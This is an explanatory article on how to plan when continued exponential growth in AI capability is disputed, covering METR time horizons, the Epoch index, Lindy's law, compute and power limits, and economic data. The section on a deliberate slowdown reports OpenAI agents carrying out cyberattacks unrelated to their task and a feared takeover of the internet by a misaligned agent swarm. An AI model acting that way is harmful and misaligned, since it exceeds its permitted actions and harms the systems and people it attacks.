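# How to plan when continued exponential growth in AI capability is disputed

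## The trends and the decisions that depend on them

Since about 2019, the difficulty of the tasks that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can complete has risen exponentially, at least on the tests researchers use to measure it. Informed people disagree about whether the rise will continue and how much it matters outside the tests. Yet anyone choosing a degree or building a data centre has to assume something about what AI will be able to do several years from now. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how AI researchers and Wall Street investors closely study a single chart of this growth for signs that it is slowing or accelerating. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the growth continues.

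### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Exponential growth curves upwards ever more steeply on an ordinary chart, but it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor.

The usual alternative is an S-curve (also called a sigmoid or logistic curve), which starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of one doubling per period, but the second has a ceiling of 100. After t periods, the first is 2^t and the second is 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^−t).

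| Periods elapsed | Exponential growth | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 |

After two periods the gap is about 3%, which most measurements would miss. After ten it is elevenfold.

### METR's time horizon

The chart that investors study comes from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It plots each AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs to do the task.

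METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out how the organisation arrives at the figure. It starts from a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all self-contained and all with a result that a computer can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. An AI agent, meaning a model equipped with tools, then attempts every task six times. Finally METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of human length t is

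p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. (This too is a logistic curve, but it runs over task length and has no bearing on whether growth over the years follows an S-curve.) If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The values have climbed from seconds to hours. The journalist Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. On the current version of the test, which has 228 tasks, METR puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at three and a half minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at about three and a half hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at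 16 hours or more, though its figure at 80% success is only about 4 hours.

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its test set has few tasks that the newest models fail. Of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or longer, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. As a result, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates the measurements. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some capabilities are still improving exponentially on it.

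A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks close to its own horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and an employee who knows the code would often be faster.

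Statisticians also have doubts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that the step from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that the doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves.

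### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon covers little beyond software. A capabilities index is broader because it merges many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Models tend to max out any one benchmark within one to three years, so no single test can track progress for long. Epoch AI's *interpreting eci* treats this as the central problem the index addresses.

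Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one index by comparing models tested on more than one of them. If the same models do well on test A and badly on test B, then B is harder, and a good result on B counts for more. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. The index shares the faults of the benchmarks it combines, above all that developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests.

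Epoch estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's own version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The Russian technology site iXBT reports both figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Over the fifteen months from GPT-5's release to November 2026, the two rates amount to gains of 17.5 and 20.5 points.

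A steady gain in index points per year can correspond to exponential growth in METR's time horizon. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to what METR has measured since 2023. However, the number of points per doubling could change.

### Why the rate matters

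The estimated doubling time of the time horizon depends on the starting year. METR gets 196 days from 2019 on, which it rounds up to seven months, 131 days (4.3 months) from 2023 on, and 89 days from 2024 on.

In the spring of 2026, METR published a figure of 16 hours for a model's 50% horizon. Reaching a working month of 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year, would take about 3.4 more doublings. That is about 24 months if each doubling takes seven months, 15 months if it takes 4.3 months, and 10 months if it takes 89 days. The milestone would then fall in the spring of 2028, the summer of 2027 or early 2027, respectively. Reaching it would mean only that a model completes half of a set of tidy, month-long software tasks.

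In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, raised her median forecast to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 arrived the next month, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative, as she writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

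### Four questions that people confuse

Much of the disagreement over AI progress comes from people answering different questions. One of the four questions is whether measured capability, as tracked by METR and Epoch, will keep growing. It has the best data of the four, and someone can answer it without an opinion on jobs or the economy.

If AI models take over more of the research that produces the next models, doubling times could shorten further. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess, from a study inside Anthropic, that the company now improves its AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago.

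A third dispute is over whether the gains carry over to real work, where instructions are vague and nobody can score the result automatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That average covers rates ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to estimate how long a task can be for an agent to succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while projections from the benchmark trend are more than 30 times as long. Both accounts can be right, because performance on real work can improve quickly while remaining far below the benchmark trend.

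What a person should do depends on the other answers and also on how bad each mistake would be. A household that thinks fast progress is unlikely may still want some protection against it, just as it insures against a fire it does not expect.

The answers can differ. Measured capability could double every four months while a hospital's staffing hardly changes, because little of its work resembles a self-contained task with a checkable result. Or capability could stop growing tomorrow, and firms could still spend a decade learning to use existing models.

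### Lead time and reversibility

How much harm a wrong assumption does depends largely on the kind of decision, including its lead time and reversibility. Lead time is the delay between committing to something and getting the benefit. Reversibility is how much of the outlay the planner can recover after changing their mind.

Lead time matters because differences in growth rates compound. Over six months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 if it doubles every seven months and 2.6 if it doubles every 4.3 months. A planner who can act within half a year hardly needs to know which rate is right. Over four years, the factors are about 116 and 2,300, and the true figure could be far below either if growth follows an S-curve with a low ceiling.

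A four-year degree is a decision at that longer range. A student who enrols in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2031 and hopes to use the qualification for decades. On any of METR's three rates, AI would reach a working-month horizon years before that graduation. A student who leaves halfway saves the remaining fees but can't recover the two years already spent.

A mortgage, by contrast, gives the buyer the house at once but commits them to payments, often for 25 or 30 years, from an income that AI might raise or remove. They can sell the house to clear the debt, at some expense, provided they don't have to sell in a bad year for house prices.

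Pension saving has the longest lead time of all, but it is unusually easy to adjust because a worker can change the next contribution at short notice. Past choices are hard to undo, because money already in the pension usually stays there until a set age, and someone who stopped saving for ten years because they believed retirement would not matter cannot recover the growth they missed.

A data centre takes years to plan, power and build. Much of the money goes into specialised chips that lose value quickly, and few other businesses could use the building if demand fell short. But a company that waits may lack capacity when customers want it. Builders can reduce these risks by working in stages, which replaces one large irreversible decision with several smaller ones.

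Options at the other end, such as a monthly software subscription or a weekend course, require so little commitment that a planner can try them and see how they work out.

### Three views on what to assume

One view is that planners should expect growth to continue or speed up, since the measured trends have held for years.

A second group expects a slowdown, or only modest effects even if there is no slowdown. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar, that METR's graph covers only software tasks, and that nobody knows whether the trend will continue.

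The third approach is to look for plans that would work across a wide range of dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs AI to stay short of superintelligence through 2027, or if it has no fallback in case the decisive events come later.

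## The case for planning on continued growth

Most people who plan on continued growth accept that it will end one day. But they think nobody can say when, so a planner should assume it will last for the next few years unless there is a specific reason to expect otherwise.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander agrees with the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. An epidemic, for example, slows down when it runs out of people to infect. But the slogan doesn't specify when a trend will level off, and for most decisions made today, a trend that levels off in thirty years is the same as one that never does. Alexander therefore argues that anyone who claims AI will stop short of some level should either present a model of what drives progress, with figures for data centres and algorithms, or explain why they reject the usual default for a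 process that nobody understands.

### Schrittwieser's extrapolation

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made a simpler case in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). He compared attitudes to AI with the first weeks of Covid-19, when many people dismissed the danger because case numbers were still small, although they were doubling. Similarly, he argued, people see a model make mistakes and conclude that AI will never do the job, forgetting that no model could attempt it a few years earlier. He extended the line on METR's chart and predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. He also expected at least one model to match human experts across many industries by the end of that year.

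The first prediction came true early by METR's 50% measure, when Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also describes models completing software tasks that would take a professional a full day. But at 80% success, even Claude Mythos Preview fell well short of eight hours that spring, and METR does not measure how long a model can work alone.

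The forecast was also an easy test of the theory, since GPT-5 was only 1.2 doublings short of eight hours in August 2025. An S-curve with a distant ceiling would also have fit the result, so the forecast's success is weak evidence about the next five years.

### Plateaus that forecasters called too early

Alexander argues that experts often expect a trend to flatten long before it does. His examples are UN projections of birth rates, official forecasts of solar power, and an S-curve that a team from Wharton fitted to METR's data in early 2026, shortly before a new model departed from the curve.

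The solar forecasts come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. For years its main scenario assumed that annual solar installations would stay at about their latest level. When installations rose instead, the agency raised the starting point and again projected no growth, as the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. The 2018 edition projected that annual installations would decline until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer describe in pv magazine a review of every edition from 1993 to 2022. The highest annual installation figure in any edition was 657 gigawatts, which one scenario reached in 2040. The world installed 593 gigawatts in 2024.

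Tom Murphy's *Whiff after whiff* (2024) compares five sets of UN birth-rate projections, made between 2010 and 2019, with what happened. In Finland, the fertility rate (the number of children a woman can expect to have) fell from 1.86 to 1.36 over those years, but the UN projected a recovery each time. It made similar mistakes about Italy, China and the United States.

These failures are real, but they are weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail. Murphy deliberately chose the countries where fertility had dropped fastest, where any forecaster who expected a more typical decline would look bad. A reader commented on his post that fertility had fallen less than the UN expected in most of the countries where future births will be concentrated. Our World in Data finds that most of the UN's past projections of total world population, some of them from the 1960s, were close to the final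 figures. According to Lopez and colleagues, the IEA was also largely right about total energy demand. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to collect many forecasts of a plateau before knowing the outcomes, but Alexander's examples are well-known misses.

South Korea's fertility forecasts are an awkward case for both sides. In 2021 the country's statistical office forecast that the fertility rate would reach a low of 0.70 in 2024 and then rise. The office had already postponed the low point repeatedly, and in October 2023 the parliament's budget office stopped assuming any recovery, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'*. Two months later the statistical office forecast a further fall to 0.65 in 2025, according to The Japan Times (2023).

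The decline ended almost at once. The fertility rate rose from its low of 0.72 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again* (2026). It reached 0.9 by the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). Part of the rise may come from a temporary increase in the number of people in their thirties. Even so, the abandoned 2021 forecast missed the low point by only one year and 0.02 children per woman. Anyone who took the earlier failed forecasts as evidence that the decline would continue did so just as it was ending.

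### What the inputs can tell a planner

A second argument is based on planned computing capacity rather than historical analogy. Data centres take years to plan and build, so planners can already see much of the capacity that will open over the next few years. According to Alexander, the forecasters who study these inputs most closely think AI can keep scaling at its current rate for another few years. After that, AI's own contribution to research might or might not speed up progress further.

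This is good evidence about computing power, but a planner wants to know about capability, and Alexander admits that the link between the two is less certain. Researchers keep finding ways around shortages of training data, but nobody knows how long they can continue. Models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data, but nobody fully understands why these scaling laws hold, so they might stop holding.

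In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the computing power used in AI could not keep growing at the previous decade's rate, because training was expensive, chips were in short supply, and very large models caused bottlenecks between processors. Since then METR's time horizon has gone from seconds to many hours. Even if CSET was right about computing power, a planner who took its forecast to mean that capability would stall would have been badly wrong. A planner who infers continued progress from a construction schedule is also predicting capability from computing power.

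### Lindy's law

Alexander proposes Lindy's law as an assumption for someone who trusts none of these models. Under this law, a process will on average last about as long again as it already has.

The calculation is short. Let T be the total life of a trend, and suppose that the probability of T exceeding t falls in proportion to 1/t. If the trend has already reached age a, the probability that it lasts beyond age t is

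P(T > t, given T > a) = (1/t) / (1/a) = a/t

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or about 22%. The ratio a/t falls to one half when the trend is 14 years old, so its median remaining life is seven years.

The reason to expect the probability to fall as 1/t comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who argued that an observer has no reason to think they have arrived at a special moment. They are equally likely to be anywhere in the lifetime of what they are observing, so there is an even chance that it has more time ahead than behind.

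Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, offers another justification, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is, and initially every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each year that the trend survives is evidence that the chance is low. After n years, the probability that it survives m more is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). A trend that has lasted seven years therefore has an 8/10 chance of lasting two more, and a 20% chance of ending within that time, which is close to Alexander's figure. The observer's estimate of the yearly chance of ending falls as the trend survives, even though the actual chance stays the same.

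The same formula gives much weaker support for continued growth over longer periods. On Alexander's assumptions, the chance that the trend ends is 36% within four years (the length of a degree), 59% within ten years, and 78% over a 25-year mortgage. So even a planner who fully accepts Lindy's law would consider continued growth more likely than not only over periods shorter than seven years.

### How the start date and the exponent change the result

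The 22% figure depends on the start date and the exponent α, both of which Alexander chooses quickly. The exponent sets how fast the trend's chance of survival falls. In the general form of the law, the probability of lasting from age a to age t is (a/t)^α, and Alexander uses α = 1. The table shows the chance that the trend ends within two years, counting from 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in years | α = 1/2 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
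|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 2017, the first large language models | 9 | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| 2023, METR's faster trend | 3 | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 2024, METR's fastest trend | 2 | 29% | 50% | 75% |

Each exponent has some theoretical support. If a trend's robustness drifts up and down at random until it hits a floor, α is 1/2, and the median remaining life is three times the current age. With α = 2, the average remaining life equals the current age, but the median is only about 0.4 times that age, or just under three years for a trend that began in 2019.

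Alexander states the law both as an average and as a median, but Ord points out that these are incompatible. With α = 1, a small chance of an enormously long life makes the average remaining life infinite. If a planner takes "on average, another seven years" literally, α must be 2, and the chance of an end within two years is then 40%.

The start date matters even more. As Alexander words the rule, the count begins when the trend last changed shape. METR's estimate of the doubling time is much shorter when measured from 2023 or 2024 than from 2019. If that acceleration is real, the current trend is only two or three years old, and the chance of another change within two years is 40% to 50%. But the next change could be a further acceleration, so these figures overstate the risk of a slowdown.

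### Whether the law applies to AI

The physicist Caves argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that Gott's reasoning fails once the observer knows the thing's age. In a large group of dogs picked without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives. But a particular 12-year-old dog does not have an even chance of reaching 24, because people know roughly how long dogs live.

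Caves tested whether Gott believed his own rule. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten, and for each of these he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

Gott's predictions have also had successes. According to Ord, Gott applied his rule to 44 plays running in New York in 1993, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within his 95% range. But that range is very wide, putting the remaining lifetime anywhere from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times it. For a trend that began in 2019, that means about nine weeks to 273 years, which is of little use to someone choosing a degree.

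Caves does accept the rule where nobody can identify any relevant time scale, and Ord adds that Gott's version depends on knowing exactly nothing. But AI researchers can roughly estimate how long a chip factory takes to build and how many more times AI spending can double before it takes up an implausible share of the world economy. Alexander offers Lindy's law only to people who reject such estimates, so his second and third arguments are alternatives. A planner who uses construction schedules to forecast the next few years cannot also claim complete ignorance and count the 22% as further support.

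People also did not come across the growth of AI capability at a random moment. Investors study METR's chart because its line has risen so dramatically. Fads attract the most attention near their peak, so someone who notices one is more likely to be late than early. It is unclear whether this applies to AI, because capability has kept growing for several years as attention to it increased.

Some trends have stopped abruptly. The airspeed record climbed for about seventy years as engineers moved from propellers to jets, and each new type of engine took over when the previous one neared its limit. The record reached about 3,500 km/h in 1976 and has not been broken since. Lindy's law, applied that year, would have given a 3% chance of the trend ending within two years. One such case does not refute the law, since events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen. But specific knowledge would have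 given a better forecast than the law. As Alexander says, an engineer could have worked out the limit of the last engine type, and an economist could have seen that no country had much reason to pay for the next one.

### One S-curve after another

Airspeed rose for so long because one technology replaced another, and defenders of continued growth say long trends normally work this way. Critics can be right that one method is reaching its limit and still be wrong about the overall trend if another method takes over. People who study bottlenecks tend to expect progress to stop too soon, because they can easily see the limits of today's method but its successor may not exist yet.

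Computer chips are the best-documented example. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every one to two years. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) examined the number of transistors per square millimetre on manufacturers' densest chips from 1959 to 2013. Six successive S-curves fitted the data better than an exponential did, even one whose growth rate was allowed to change once. Along each curve, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. New techniques, such as a different type of transistor or a finer method of printing circuits, appear to have started these rises.

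So the long-run trend held for half a century, but it was flat for about a third of that time. A pause like that would matter much more for AI. In three years, the time horizon would grow about 35-fold if it doubled every seven months, and about 330-fold if it doubled every 4.3 months. Chip density grows only two- to fourfold in the same period. A planner could therefore be right that AI growth will resume and still have forecasts that are far off for the whole life of a loan or a building.

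The next S-curve is not guaranteed to start when the last one flattens. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main discoveries behind today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design these models use) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step before answering in 2024. The recent gaps are seven, five and two years, which supports the idea that new methods now arrive quickly. But one earlier gap lasted 43 years, including two "AI winters" in which funding and interest collapsed, although chess programs kept improving during that time.

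The list probably exaggerates the acceleration, because recent steps are easier to remember than old ones, and some of the latest may look minor in twenty years. But far more people are now looking for the next method than in 1980, with far more funding. That is a reason to expect shorter gaps than in the past, though planners can't use it to predict when the next breakthrough will come.

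## The case for planning on a slowdown or on modest effects

Some people advise against planning on continued growth because they expect growth in AI capability to slow soon. Others accept that capability may keep growing fast but expect the economy to change at its usual pace. The two views depend on different facts. A shortage of chips could slow capability growth, while the pace of economic change depends on how quickly firms, regulators and customers adapt.

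### Why a growth model needs an end

Alexander concedes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that every exponential eventually levels off. Critics of exponential forecasts think most forecasters take this too lightly. Growth uses up whatever feeds it, such as energy, materials or easy gains in efficiency, so a chart that only rises leaves out the later part of the process. The critics consider such a model incomplete until it includes the inputs that growth depends on and an estimate, even a wide range, of when they will run short. A forecaster with that specific knowledge does not need Lindy's law.

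The critics care about this because charts that seem to rise for ever tempt people into foolish financial and personal decisions. Declining to forecast when the rise will end does not protect them. An investor who keeps everything in shares because they never think about a crash loses as much in one as an investor who confidently predicted there would be none. Likewise, a student who drops out because a chart shows AI overtaking their profession has bet that the trend will last, even if they never asked when it might end.

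The exponential is still a good forecasting tool over short periods, and a bad guess at an S-curve's ceiling can make a forecast worse. The criticism therefore matters little for a six-month plan but a great deal for a 25-year loan. Critics also have to say which input will run short and roughly when.

### Chips and money

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. Mobile phone adoption only doubled each year at its fastest. Epoch examined four things that might stop the growth in computing power: electricity supply, chip factory capacity, the stock of training data, and a "latency wall", a limit on training speed caused by unavoidable delays in the computation.

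Getting enough chips has since become a question of money. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the total build-out would have to accelerate for scaling to continue. Epoch thinks this would require dramatic economic changes. If AI spending doubled every year from $1 trillion, it would reach $16 trillion after four years, or about a seventh of today's world output of roughly $110 trillion a year. Investors would stop well before then unless AI had already made the economy much larger.

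The leading developers could increase their computing power by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power, most of which probably goes to other users. But they can make that gain only once. If they had a quarter of the total and took over all the rest, their computing power would rise fourfold, which is one year's growth at the earlier rate.

A slower build-out would not necessarily slow capability growth by the same amount, because developers also find more efficient methods. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR was confident the recent speed-up at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is evidence that progress does not depend on spending alone, but METR did not find that Anthropic could have made the same progress with less compute.

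### Power and construction

The record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Total demand is expected to grow far more slowly. In *Why AI is slowing down in 2026*, the blogger daveshap cites a forecast by S&P Global and 451 Research that US data centres will need 75.8 gigawatts in 2026 and 134.4 gigawatts in 2030, which is growth of about 15% a year. The largest site can grow faster than the total while it is a small share of it, but not indefinitely.

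These forecasts are too uncertain to establish when a slowdown would come. S&P and 451 Research expected US demand to reach 108 gigawatts in 2028, while BloombergNEF did not expect it to reach 106 gigawatts until 2035. Whatever happened to the power supply, measured capability did not slow down in 2026.

Construction time may matter more than the number of gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger sites take longer to build. xAI finished Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 chips that draws about 300 megawatts, in 122 days, but a site of that size typically takes one to two years. A site that draws more than a gigawatt usually takes one to three years. Meta expects its Hyperion site, at over 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years and be finished in late 2029 or 2030.

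If each generation of data centres has ten times the capacity of the one before, capacity grows tenfold a year when a generation takes one year to build, 3.2-fold when it takes two, and 1.8-fold when it takes four. A developer can avoid this slowdown by starting the next site before finishing the current one, but investors then have to commit the money before anyone knows what the current generation of models will earn. Long lead times therefore slow growth mainly when investors are cautious.

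### Data

Developers increase their computing power far faster than people write new text, so they increasingly train models on the models' own attempts at tasks. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of software. A data shortage might therefore make progress uneven, with scores on METR's tasks still rising while models improve slowly at work that nobody can score automatically. A planner who does that kind of work would notice the slowdown years before it appeared in the scores.

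METR saw no convincing evidence that a significant bottleneck in data, computing power for training or experiments, or algorithmic progress would take effect at Anthropic within 12 months, ETV Bharat reports. Few outsiders have had such good evidence, since METR worked with internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. However, its view changed during the assessment, it says it may have missed some bottlenecks, and it studied only one company. Twelve months is also shorter than most of the commitments that depend on whether a shortage is coming, and money could still run short in 2029 even if METR is right about 2027.

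### A deliberate slowdown

People could also slow AI progress on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He had rejected the idea in 2023, when he thought models were too weak for researchers to learn much from extra time. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task, including one on the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was more capable but just as misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) could take over the entire internet.

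He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But President Trump called the concerns a hoax and said the United States must stay ahead of China. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, called the risks overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected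 Anthropic of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, and said that companies could slow down without anyone's permission. China's foreign ministry criticised fear-driven calls to curb AI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*.

Amodei's follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), described a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. It proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI's contribution to its own development. Meanwhile, the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and had backed outside evaluators, but neither measure limits how fast a company may develop AI.

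The delays so far are small. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build a more capable one, and it wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and that the company released several models on schedule that autumn. Its author still believes that Anthropic did delay something, because the company told investors about a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

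A six-week delay would set a forecast back by about a third of a doubling if the time horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's figure for the period since 2023. To estimate the effect of the mandatory wait, suppose that a developer needs six months for each generation of models and that the wait adds its full length to this cycle. The doubling time would then rise from 131 days to between 175 and 197, which would at most slow progress to its average rate since 2019. The true effect would probably be smaller, because work could continue during the wait.

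Even the delay of a year or two that Amodei hopes for would matter much more to some planners than to others. At the recent pace, a one-year delay would leave the time horizon on any given date about one-seventh as long as it would otherwise have been. Yet each milestone would arrive only a year later, which hardly matters to someone taking out a 25-year mortgage.

A deliberate slowdown is also harder to predict than a shortage of chips or power. The Straits Times considers significant legislation or global cooperation unlikely until a major incident occurs, so rules might arrive suddenly, and a later government might lift them just as fast. And a company can restrict what it sells without slowing its research. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026, so customers had access to less capability than existed.

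### AI as a normal technology

The other position does not depend on any of these limits mattering soon. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through the economy much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They do not think its effects will be small, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, whose arrival would make past experience irrelevant.

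They divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. Narayanan illustrates these with language models in a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Invention produces the model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. In early adoption, individuals might use AI to make simple apps, and in adaptation, people reorganise what they do around the new tool. METR's chart and Epoch's index measure only the first stage. A high score shows that a method has improved, but a product built on it may still be useless to a particular customer. Naam's figures for AI agents on companies' own tasks point to the same gap between scores and usefulness.

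Narayanan and Kapoor expect the adoption of AI in safety-critical work to lag decades behind capability, because organisations, professions and regulators can change only so fast. On this view, regulators would not approve AI systems any sooner even if models' time horizons doubled every four months.

A faster trend in capability therefore doesn't count against the thesis, nor does a disappointing model support it. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 let many people down in 2025. The follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, calls this strange and says that readers whom GPT-5 had won over might not have understood the argument. It also acknowledges that the view can look almost tautological. This is a weakness for planners, because a prediction of gradual change over decades is compatible with almost anything that happens in a single year. Testing it requires data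 on adoption and output.

The political writer Richard Hanania reaches a similar position by looking at past forecasts. He separates the prediction that AI will get much better very quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, and that this makes the lack of resulting growth and job losses more puzzling.

### What US economic data show

US statistics give his question some force. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the previous two years, when AI models improved enormously.

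*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on AI's economic effects as mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark but no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Any effect on the whole economy is still hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

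Construction spending is weak evidence of whether AI is useful, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody later wants what it produces. For the same reason, the economy's 4.3% annualised growth in the third quarter of 2026 does not settle whether AI is useful. AI investment contributed to that growth, but so did consumer spending, and quarterly figures are volatile.

### What economists and forecasters expect

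Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public what they expect AI to do to the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people about eight hours on average. The researchers described three levels of capability that AI might reach by 2030 and asked for forecasts under each, which separated beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy.

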